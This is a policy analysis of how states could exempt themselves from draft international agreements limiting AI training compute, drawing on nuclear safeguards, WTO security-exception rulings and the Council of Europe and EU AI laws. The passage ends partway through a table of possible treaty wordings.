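# Unilateral exemptions in international agreements on AI compute

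## Compute agreements and how a party can exempt itself

A compute agreement is an international agreement that limits AI training runs, AI chips or their use. "Compute" means the computing power that trains or runs an AI system, and researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic). As of December 2026 no governments have concluded such an agreement, though several research groups have published drafts. Under these drafts, as under older arms control treaties, a state that has accepted a limit may later want to be released from it, for one project or altogether, and the text of the agreement or the state's own law may let it release itself. A unilateral exemption is any route by which one party can free itself from an obligation without the others' consent.

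### Why compute, and how a limit would work

Negotiators who want to slow AI development can count few of the things it depends on. Algorithms are ideas, data costs almost nothing to copy, and researchers can work anywhere. AI chips are easier to count because they are physical, expensive and made by very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how concentrated the supply chain is. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A frontier developer needs thousands of the finished chips, usually housed in large buildings with conspicuous cooling equipment and heavy electricity demand.

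The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Because chips differ in speed, drafters count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Its peak speed is about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice, often around 40 per cent. At that rate, a thousand H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, and ten thousand reach it in about three days.

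*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed draft agreements. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Anyone keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to declare the cluster and keep it in a monitored facility.

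Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the owner of a permitted private cluster could hardly use it for a forbidden run. But the cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP in eighteen days, and a run of that size without approval would already be a breach. The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is low by industry standards. Two openly available models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), exceed it. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Better algorithms also get more capability from the same compute each year, so their draft restricts some AI research as well and lets the parties revise the thresholds.

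An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Its voting rules would determine how far either country could block action against itself. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the verification. The draft relies on export controls, sanctions and visa bans for enforcement and, if those fail, on disrupting a forbidden project.

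A limit of this kind works in six steps. The parties set a training threshold, the amount of training compute above which a run needs monitoring or is illegal. Each party declares its chips and their location. Monitors check what the declared chips are doing, using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, or on-site staff. Inspectors visit sites that the declarations leave in doubt, and may use a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that another party suspects. A common body, or each party for itself, then decides whether a breach took place. If it did, the response can range from a demand to switch the chips off to sanctions or stronger measures.

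Several of these links need the suspected state's cooperation, and satellites are a weak substitute for it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. By the formula above, a site with a tenth of that capacity completes a forbidden run in a month. Commercial records reveal more but leave gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but identified the facilities that house only 15 per cent of them. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies with access to sales records and informants would presumably do better.

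Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips already inside a monitored facility, where the operator can cut the power to the whole building as a last resort. They also expect hidden chips to be a problem mainly at the start of an agreement, because the hidden stock cannot grow if every new chip goes into a monitored facility. Both conclusions concern technical feasibility, and they expressly leave law and sovereignty aside. But cutting the power is reliable only while the government that controls the site permits it, and the uncounted stock can grow every year if a party may lawfully keep some chips out of the count.

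A compute agreement is enforceable if the other parties can detect, attribute and respond to a breach. They must be able to learn of a run or a cluster above the limit, show who is responsible and that the conduct breaches a duty binding on that party, and then stop the breach or penalize it. Even perfect satellite coverage is of little use if the run it reveals is lawful.

### Five routes to a unilateral exemption

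The routes differ in who acts and in which link fails.

| Route | What it does | Who invokes it | Link that breaks | What the other parties lose first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | Leaves a class of activity, such as national defence, outside the agreement from the start | The government that assigns a site or project to the excluded class | Declaration: the chips never enter the count | Detection |
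| Security exception | Lets a party depart, for reasons of security, from an obligation that does apply | The party's government, which under a self-judging clause also decides whether the conditions hold | Finding: others may see the run but cannot call it a breach | Attribution |
| Refusal of inspection, or national waiver | Keeps inspectors out, or uses a power in the party's own law to set aside a treaty duty | The authorities of the state that hosts the site | Inspection: the suspicion stays unresolved | Detection |
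| Veto | Stops a common body from reaching a decision | A member of that body with a blocking vote | Finding or response | Attribution or response |
| Withdrawal | Ends all of the party's obligations, usually after a notice period | Any party that the withdrawal clause covers | Every link, once the notice period has run | All three |

The other parties accepted most of these routes when they signed a text containing the relevant clause, though they did not agree to any particular use of it. An authorised exemption, by contrast, takes effect only when a common body or the other parties approve it. National waivers differ from the other routes in the table because a legislature can create one whether or not the treaty allows it. The other parties may first learn of a waiver when an inspector is refused entry.

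The wording of an exemption can determine whether other parties learn that it is being used. Suppose a defence ministry wants to train a model using 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the agreement's limit. Under a scope exclusion for national defence, the ministry need not tell anyone. Under a security exception, the limit still applies to the ministry, so the government must at some point claim the exception, which alerts the other parties.

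States contest the scope of an agreement early. After more than ten years of talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, governments still disagree about whether the description of the weapons should include the word "lethal". Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it. Most states wanted it removed, and some warned that keeping it would create a loophole for weapons that only injure people or damage objects. Bruun and colleagues interpret these disputes over definitions as disagreement about which weapons a future instrument should exclude. There is little reason to expect a negotiation over "military compute" to go more smoothly.

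Unilateral exemptions differ from reservations, although both narrow a state's obligations. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a reservation is a statement a state makes when signing or joining a treaty to exclude or modify the legal effect of particular provisions for itself. The other parties can read it before they rely on that state's restraint, and they can object to it. The treaty can also prohibit reservations altogether. A state uses an exemption later, perhaps years after joining, when the other parties have already given up projects of their own.

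A plain violation involves no legal claim. If a government trains a forbidden model in a hidden facility and denies doing so, the other parties may respond as soon as they can prove it. A government that invokes an exemption claims that the agreement permits its conduct. If it is right, a party that retaliates by suspending its own obligations may itself be in breach. In practice, a violation can lead to a claimed exemption, because a government that is caught has an incentive to look for an exception that covers what it did. It is more likely to succeed if the exception is broad.

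### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No binding compute agreement exists, and no government has announced negotiations on one. Bruun and colleagues judge that much of the international discussion of AI and security in 2025 was still exploratory, with governments settling terms and listing concerns. There was more activity in 2026, most of it between the United States and China.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for the technology, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's State Council calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The official statements,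 quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), otherwise match closely. Both say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither commits either country to any limit.

*US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, an opinion article by Bharath Reddy published in The Indian Express the week of that summit, explains why one should not expect more. Reddy, of the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, sees a collective action problem among companies and among countries, in which none can slow down because of the others. He considers incident notification the most feasible form of cooperation, ahead of common testing methods and identity checks for users of dangerous models. Events since then mostly support his view.

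Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The understanding covers the use of AI in war, not training runs. It also has little legal weight. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains it, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a more general remark by Xi about working together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

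The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details about their content, timing or how they would apply to the two countries. The move was still new for Trump, who, according to the same report, has been adamant that regulation would hold back American innovation. VOA also quotes him as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

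On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each firm. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), so it sets no binding limit. No foreign government is a party to it.

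The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November as members of Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with AI supply chains. In the full text, available in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories declare a common understanding that sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure need protection, and they resolve to establish working groups. The declaration contains no limit on compute and no inspections, so a signatory would not need an exemption. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists its non-binding character among the criticisms of the wider initiative.

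Even so, EU countries objected shortly before the signing to vague definitions and risks to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Washington still expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later. If governments worry about their autonomy under a declaration without obligations, they will probably demand exemptions from a treaty with inspectors.

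Industry has recently asked for more than governments have offered. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November, calls for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and for developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. It would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, rather than by compute. The proposal is not binding on any state.

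The chip controls that companies must obey today are national rules, and a government that makes a rule alone needs no exemption because it can change the rule. The clearest example is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued that January. It extended American export controls on advanced chips to destinations worldwide, including many chips made abroad with American technology. It gave easier terms to companies headquartered in a list of favoured countries, and it also controlled the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) of the most compute-intensive models. In practice, the framework affected other countries' data-centre plans much as an international regime would have. The department rescinded it in May without needing any other government's consent.

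A government can tighten export controls as easily as it can loosen them. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, The Straits Times reported. Congress is also working on the MATCH Act, which would further limit what ASML may sell to Chinese customers and which machines it may service in China. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose the bill, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026), but Congress can pass it without their agreement.

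## Leaving military and national-security computing out of scope

A scope exclusion for national defence can be full or partial. A full exclusion frees a defence ministry from declaring chips at an excluded data centre, admitting inspectors or observing any limit on training, so a military training run of any size is lawful. A partial exclusion removes only the duties to declare chips and admit inspectors. Because the prohibition still applies, the other parties can call a forbidden run a breach if a defector or a foreign intelligence service exposes it, whereas under a full exclusion the same evidence would only cause embarrassment.

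### The wording in two existing AI laws

Governments have already written exclusions of this kind into AI law. One is in the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature in September 2024. The Convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, and it obliges parties to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit compute, but diplomats drafting a scope clause for a compute agreement would probably start from the Convention's clause.

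The treaty text from the Council of Europe (2024) has three exclusions, all in Article 3. A party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though it may still apply the Convention to its intelligence services. Either way, the activities must respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's own democratic institutions. The defence clause has no such option or condition: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

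According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters took the language of the defence clause from the organisation's own Statute, which excludes defence from everything the Council does. A compute agreement between the United States and China would inherit no such rule, so the clause is poor evidence that an AI treaty has to leave defence out.

The national-security clause is better evidence, and it is loosely worded. Many activities are "related to" national security in some way, and Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the clause as a "blanket exemption". The explanatory report gives a narrower reading, under which a dual-use system stays in scope to the extent that its intended uses are unrelated to national security. But the report is expressly not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

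Article 3 also exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption is reasonable in a treaty about AI's effects on people, but it would defeat the purpose of a compute agreement, because almost every training run is development work on a system that is not yet available.

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems on the EU market, has a narrower exclusion than the Convention. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts systems only insofar as they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act's rules apply again if the same system is put to civilian use, whereas a project that serves national security among other aims arguably falls outside the Convention. Both exclusions apply whatever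 type of entity does the work, so a private contractor can benefit as much as an army.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), argues that this last feature conflicts with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2020 the court held that the national security exception in EU law covers purely governmental activity and does not extend to measures that place obligations on private companies. The member states wrote the wider exclusion into the Act anyway. Vogiatzoglou worries about abuse, since governments disagree about what national security means and it is hard to separate from ordinary public security. But the exclusion might also be less useful than it looks, because a company that supplies both an intelligence agency and the police would have to develop two systems, one of which complies with the Act, and that may not be profitable.

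This commercial restraint would hardly work on chips. A software supplier has to build and maintain a second product, whereas a data-centre operator only has to load a different job. The same 10,000 chips can train a targeting model in March and a general-purpose model in April, with no change to the building. Outsiders could confirm exclusively military use only by inspecting the workload, which the exclusion prevents. Drafters of a compute agreement could therefore define the exclusion by purpose, which nobody can check, or by site, which exempts everything the government runs there but may at least let the other parties know where the site is.

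The EU says it left out military AI partly because public international law is the more appropriate framework for it (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*). International law on military AI has developed slowly. The Convention leaves defence out. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but Bruun and colleagues report that both are limited to non-military uses. A separate General Assembly resolution on military AI in December 2025 provided only for three days of informal exchanges, and the United States and Russia still voted against it.

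In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan and the EU, but not China or Russia. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, and the database showed no date of entry into force. On ratifying, the EU declared that it would apply the Convention to private actors through the AI Act, which brings in the Act's own exclusion. The proposal text at EU Monitor presents both exclusions together and adds that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. It is still unclear how broadly "related to" will be read, since the database lists no state as bound by the treaty yet.

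### Two precedents from nuclear safeguards

Nuclear arms control has had exclusions for much longer. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to make nuclear weapons and requires them to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five members the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States, have no such duty. Industrialised countries without nuclear weapons resented this, and by late 1967 the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty. President Johnson then offered to open all American nuclear activities to inspection, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer.

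The US safeguards agreement with the IAEA still uses Johnson's phrase, leaving out facilities associated with activities of "direct national security significance". *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Additional Protocol*, part of *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, dates the agreement to December 1980. The United States gives the IAEA a list of the other facilities and, according to the agreement's text at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), may add or remove entries "as it deems appropriate". The later Additional Protocol widened what the United States declares and where inspectors may go, but Article 1.b repeats the exclusion.

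OpenJurist's *22 USC 8101* records Congress's finding that the United States will allow no inspections and make no declarations concerning locations, information or activities of direct national security significance. OpenJurist's *TITLE 22* contains a further rule for current and former Defense and Energy Department sites of such significance. The exclusion can also cover contractors. *National security exclusion*, a section of the Pentagon's procurement rules, describes the Protocol as permitting the United States "unilaterally to declare exclusions". When a contractor has to report an activity to the IAEA, the Pentagon's program manager first assesses whether national security is at stake.

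These exclusions are about as broad as possible, but they have done little damage to the treaty because inspections in the United States were never meant to prove the absence of nuclear weapons, which everyone knows the country has. Congress's findings describe American implementation of the Protocol as "completely voluntary", a way of showing commitment and of putting American civil industry under the same inspections as its competitors. The other parties therefore lose nothing that the treaty promised them when the IAEA cannot enter a US weapons laboratory. In a compute agreement, however, the United States and China would be the two countries whose restraint mattered most, and their defence sites would be among the places best able to break the limit. The American precedent shows that great powers demand such exclusions, but not that a compute agreement would work with them.

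The provision on naval reactors is a closer parallel, because it applies to states that have given up nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid nuclear-powered submarines, and some submarine reactors run on highly enriched uranium that could also go into a bomb. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's 1972 model for safeguards agreements, lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards while it is in a military use that the treaty permits. The procedure has several steps:

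- The state informs the IAEA and confirms that the material will not go into nuclear weapons while it is outside safeguards.
- The state and the IAEA agree an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
- The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.
- Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

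The IAEA's agreement covers timing, procedure and reporting. It does not involve approving the military activity or learning its secrets.

No state had used paragraph 14 when, in September 2021, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership under which Australia would acquire nuclear-powered submarines. China objects that transferring weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons defeats the purpose of the treaty, and argues that all IAEA members should decide whether paragraph 14 applies. Australia answers that the provision exists for naval propulsion. It has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme, and the reactors are to arrive as complete, welded units. The three countries' agreement on the transfers took effect in January 2025. Australia began negotiating its paragraph 14 arrangement with the IAEA in 2023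 but had not concluded it by mid-2025. Brazil, which enriches uranium itself and is building its own nuclear submarine, has opened similar talks, so the Australian terms will matter to Brazil too.

A compute agreement could borrow the accounting in paragraph 14. A government would report how many chips it had moved into defence use but not what they did there, so the other parties would at least know the size of the exemption. Inspectors would learn less from returned chips than from returned uranium, which they can measure, because a chip comes back unchanged whatever it computed.

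### What one excluded site can do

An excluded site with 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, it would reach 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in the MIRI draft, in 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. In a year, it could complete about 126 runs of that size, or a single run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly thirty times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

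| H100s at the excluded site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Largest run in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | About one year | 10^24 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

The share of the world's compute that an exclusion removes is the wrong measure of its risk, because a small exclusion can still permit a very large training run. Excluding ten thousand chips would remove only about 0.05 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted, but could permit a run 126 times over the agreement's limit. Another exclusion might remove a million chips, about 5 per cent of the total, but only in isolated clusters of 80 H100s. None of those 12,500 clusters could reach 10^24 FLOP in much less than a year, so this exclusion would be safer despite covering a hundred times as many chips. This assumes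 that the clusters work separately, and software that spreads one training run over many sites would weaken the point.

The size of an excluded site at signing matters less than whether chips can be moved into it later. Suppose a ministry declares a site with 1,000 H100s, enough to complete a forbidden run in 29 days. If it then brings in 9,000 more from a commercial data centre, the run would take three days. If chips were counted as they entered the site, the other parties would see 9,000 leave the monitored stock and could ask why. Otherwise, the only limit on the site's size would be the country's total chip supply. A government could also expand the exclusion without moving any hardware if it can reclassify a commercial data centre as a defence contractor's facility.

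A government can also copy a model trained at the site to a civilian company in an afternoon, since a trained model is a file. Both AI laws partly address this. A system with a civilian use has to comply with the AI Act. Under the Convention's explanatory report, a system that leaves the research stage should in principle comply, including in how its developers designed it. Compliance after training may be soon enough for a law about the uses of AI, but it is too late for an agreement meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

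### Drafts that refuse the exclusion

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, two AI policy researchers, drafted a treaty for a global compute cap with no military exclusion. Each party would prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a threshold initially set at 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safety regulations. Annual conferences would review the upper threshold.

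The draft is much less definite about verification. States would report their "large concentrations of advanced hardware", but the text gives no figure for "large". They would also commit to negotiating a protocol on investigations by independent evaluators. A government that wanted no inspectors on its bases could sign the ban and then try to exclude those bases from the protocol. If it succeeded, the agreement would contain a partial military exclusion. That would still be better than a full exclusion, because a secret military run would remain illegal.

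In a 2023 policy paper, Miotti and Wasil proposed allowing a single international laboratory under tight security, the Multinational AGI Consortium, to train above the threshold while everyone else stayed below it. Their treaty text does not mention the laboratory. Unlike a defence exclusion, this exemption would cover one known site that all the parties had agreed to.

One critic of the idea replied that there should be "zero exceptions". The critic argued that if the threshold is low enough that exceeding it is surely safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own critical projects. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure, the laboratory cannot safely exceed it either. The critic added that governments might accept that a line is too dangerous for anyone to cross, but will not accept that it is too dangerous for everyone except a more responsible group.

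The dilemma is persuasive if the main danger is that developers lose control of a system, because the nationality of the staff would make no difference. It is weaker if the danger is a race between rivals or misuse by one government, since a shared laboratory could reduce both. It also leaves out the possibility that the threshold is set cautiously, so that some runs above it are probably safe under close supervision. The point about persuasion is harder to answer. If a state has cancelled a military project while a laboratory it does not control continues its work, that state will soon ask for its own exemption.

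### The case for leaving defence out

Governments have real reasons to keep inspectors away from military computing. An inspector who learns what a defence cluster is training may also learn what an air force can target or which codes an intelligence service can break. Knowing just the number and location of the chips would help an enemy plan a strike. Managed access can protect some of these secrets, though probably not the location.

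The other argument is that the major military powers may sign only an agreement that excludes defence. Past negotiations give this some support. Johnson's 1967 offer on safeguards included an exclusion. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed the Convention on AI, which has exclusions of its own, and SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* treats such exclusions as usually necessary to satisfy many governments. The United States and Russia voted against informal exchanges on military AI, which suggests that an agreement to put inspectors on military bases would meet much stronger resistance.

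But states have accepted obligations on national security without a full exclusion. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023) pointed out during the Convention's drafting that the main United Nations human rights covenants treat national security as a ground for restricting rights. Any restriction must have a clear basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The security services remain covered by the treaty and have to justify what they do. Under that model, a security exception would replace the scope exclusion, and its value would depend on who judges the justification. The covenants' obligations are also easier for states to accept, because they do not require intelligence agencies to let foreign inspectors into their computer rooms.

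Whether participation justifies excluding military computing depends on the agreement's purpose. If the main purpose is to keep dangerous models away from criminals, limits on commercial developers achieve a good deal even if militaries train without limits. If the purpose is to stop anyone from building a system that nobody can control, a full defence exclusion defeats it, because each military would know that its rival could lawfully train at any scale. Such an agreement could allow at most a partial exclusion, in which inspectors stay out of defence facilities but the ministry must obey the training limit and report every chip that goes in.

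## Security exceptions that the invoking state judges

A security exception is self-judging when the state that invokes it also decides whether its conditions hold. Whether an exception is self-judging can depend on a few words. If a treaty permits measures "necessary" for a party's security, a tribunal can ask whether a measure was necessary, but if the treaty permits measures that the party "considers necessary", the tribunal can ask little more than whether the party honestly holds that view.

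The model for such clauses is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty on trade in goods that is now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law. Article XXI(b) permits a member to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms and military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025) points out that negotiators kept close to this model nearly fifty years later in the WTO's agreements on services and intellectual property. The drafters of a compute agreement would probably use it too.

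The text leaves unclear whether "it considers" also governs the list of circumstances. If it does, a member can declare an emergency on its own judgment, and only its own restraint limits the exception. The phrase was added late in the drafting. *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* (2018) reproduces an earlier draft without it, which exempted wartime and emergency measures "relating to" essential security and forbade members to use them as a disguised restriction on trade. The WTO panel report *Russia* (2019) quotes the American delegate's explanation of the final text in July 1947. He wanted some latitude for security, but not so much that countries could adopt "measures which really have a commercial purpose".

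### What the judges were willing to review

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, ruled on the shorter wording in 1986. Nicaragua had sued the United States over its support for the contra rebels, the mining of Nicaraguan harbours and a trade embargo. Their 1956 friendship treaty exempted measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the judges contrasted this text with Article XXI of GATT and concluded that they could apply the exception themselves. They would ask whether the risk to American security was reasonable and whether the measures were "not merely useful but 'necessary'". The embargo failed this test. According to a passage of the ruling quoted in the trade bulletin SUNS (1986), the judges had no evidence of how Nicaraguan policies had become a threat to essential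 American interests.

Nicaragua also challenged the embargo under GATT, but the panel did not rule on the security claim. Its terms of reference, set out in GATT (1986), barred it from examining the validity of the American invocation of Article XXI or the motivation for it. This limit came more from procedure than from the words "it considers". Until 1989, GATT members set up panels and fixed their terms by consensus, so the United States could refuse any panel with wider powers.

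*Questions of Mutual Assistance* (Djibouti v. France), which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decided in 2008, involved a self-judging clause. Djibouti had asked for the French file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who died in Djibouti in 1995. A 1986 convention allowed either state to refuse such a request if it "considers" that compliance is likely to harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. The ICJ accepted that France had very wide discretion, but held that France had to exercise it in good faith. The court checked whether the competent French authority had taken the decision and whether its reasons were of a type that the convention allowed. The investigating judge in Paris had explained that the file contained intelligence documents. The ICJ accepted this explanation as sufficient, although it did not make clear why France could not send part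 of the file with passages blacked out.

France lost on one point, because the convention required reasons for every refusal and the French ambassador's letter gave none. The judges added that citing the security clause alone would not have been enough, since a short explanation helps a state show its good faith and lets the other side adjust its request. France could still rely on the exception because the convention did not make it conditional on giving reasons. A treaty drafter can prevent that outcome by adding one sentence that imposes this condition.

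A WTO panel report first interpreted Article XXI in April 2019, as the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* records. From 2014, Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia argued that Article XXI was entirely self-judging, so the panel could not review its claim. The United States, a third party in the dispute, called it "non-justiciable". The panel conceded that the clause's grammar allowed Russia's reading, but rejected that reading because listing circumstances would serve no purpose if each member could interpret them as it liked. It then determined which questions under the clause it would judge itself and which it would leave to Russia.

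| Question | Who decides | Result for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency, and did the state act during it? | The panel | Yes. By December 2016 the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict |
| Which security interests are essential? | The state, in good faith | Russia only alluded to the security of its border, which the panel called "minimally satisfactory" |
| Could the measure protect those interests? | The state, unless the connection is implausible | The connection was plausible, because the measures restricted traffic across that border |
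| Was the measure necessary? | The state alone | The panel did not examine it |

Russia won without naming the conflict it was relying on. It put a "hypothetical question" to the panel about unrest in a neighbouring country. When the panel asked how closely this matched reality, Russia pointed to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's own trade reports, which mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel accepted this because the situation was so close to war, and said that a state further from armed conflict would have to describe its interests in more detail. *Separating the Political from the Economic* says it is still unclear how much more detail would be needed. Its economic analysis also finds obvious commercial motives for the Russian restrictions, which makes the good-faith test look lenient.

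A state can fail this test. In 2020, a WTO panel rejected part of Saudi Arabia's security defence in a case about a pirate broadcaster because it saw no plausible connection between the country's break with Qatar and its failure to prosecute the pirates.

Panels decided the American steel and aluminium cases on the exception's objective conditions. In March 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. It argued that imports, amid global excess steelmaking capacity, were weakening industries its military depended on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained, and panels ruled for all four on 9 December 2022. They found that global overcapacity was not a war or an emergency in international relations. The exception therefore did not apply, and the panels did not have to decide whether the United States had acted in good faith.

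### A ruling without a remedy

The United States rejected the rulings, said it would not remove the tariffs in response, and in January 2023 appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. The WTO's members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. An unadopted report binds nobody, so the complainants gained no right to a remedy even though the panels had ruled in their favor.

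Davies argues in *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* that the text and context of Article XXI do not support the American reading. But the United States has called a state's authority to decide on its own security an "inherent right", and a procedural route lets it act on that view whatever a panel concludes.

Three days after the steel rulings, China filed a WTO complaint (DS615) about the export restrictions that Washington introduced in October 2022 on advanced chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry said the restrictions threatened the stability of global supply chains, according to the Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. China's request for consultations was the first step in a long procedure. When Taiwan asked to join the consultations in January 2023, the USTR, the office that conducts American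 trade policy, replied with the reservation that national security issues are not open to WTO review.

In January 2026 the USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* still listed the dispute as pending.

Under the reasoning in the Russia case, a panel could examine whether the controls have a close and genuine relationship to military supply, or whether relations between the two countries amount to an emergency. The United States could easily justify controls on chips for a weapons laboratory as related to military supply. It would have more difficulty with chips for an online retailer, though it could argue that the retailer's data centre might also train military models. The panel in the Russia case also held that political or economic differences are not an emergency by themselves, but it counted "heightened tension or crisis",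 so both sides could argue the point. A challenge would be awkward for China because, as a third party in that case, it supported wide discretion for states in defining their own security interests. If China won, the United States could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

### Three wordings for a compute agreement

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and its drafters want a security exception instead of a scope exclusion. They could choose among wordings like these:

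| Possible clause | What a reviewer could examine | What the party decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing in this Agreement prevents a Party from conducting a training run that it considers necessary for its essential security interests." | Good faith: whether the party names a real security interest and whether the run could plausibly serve it | Whether the run is necessary, and whether circumstances justify it |
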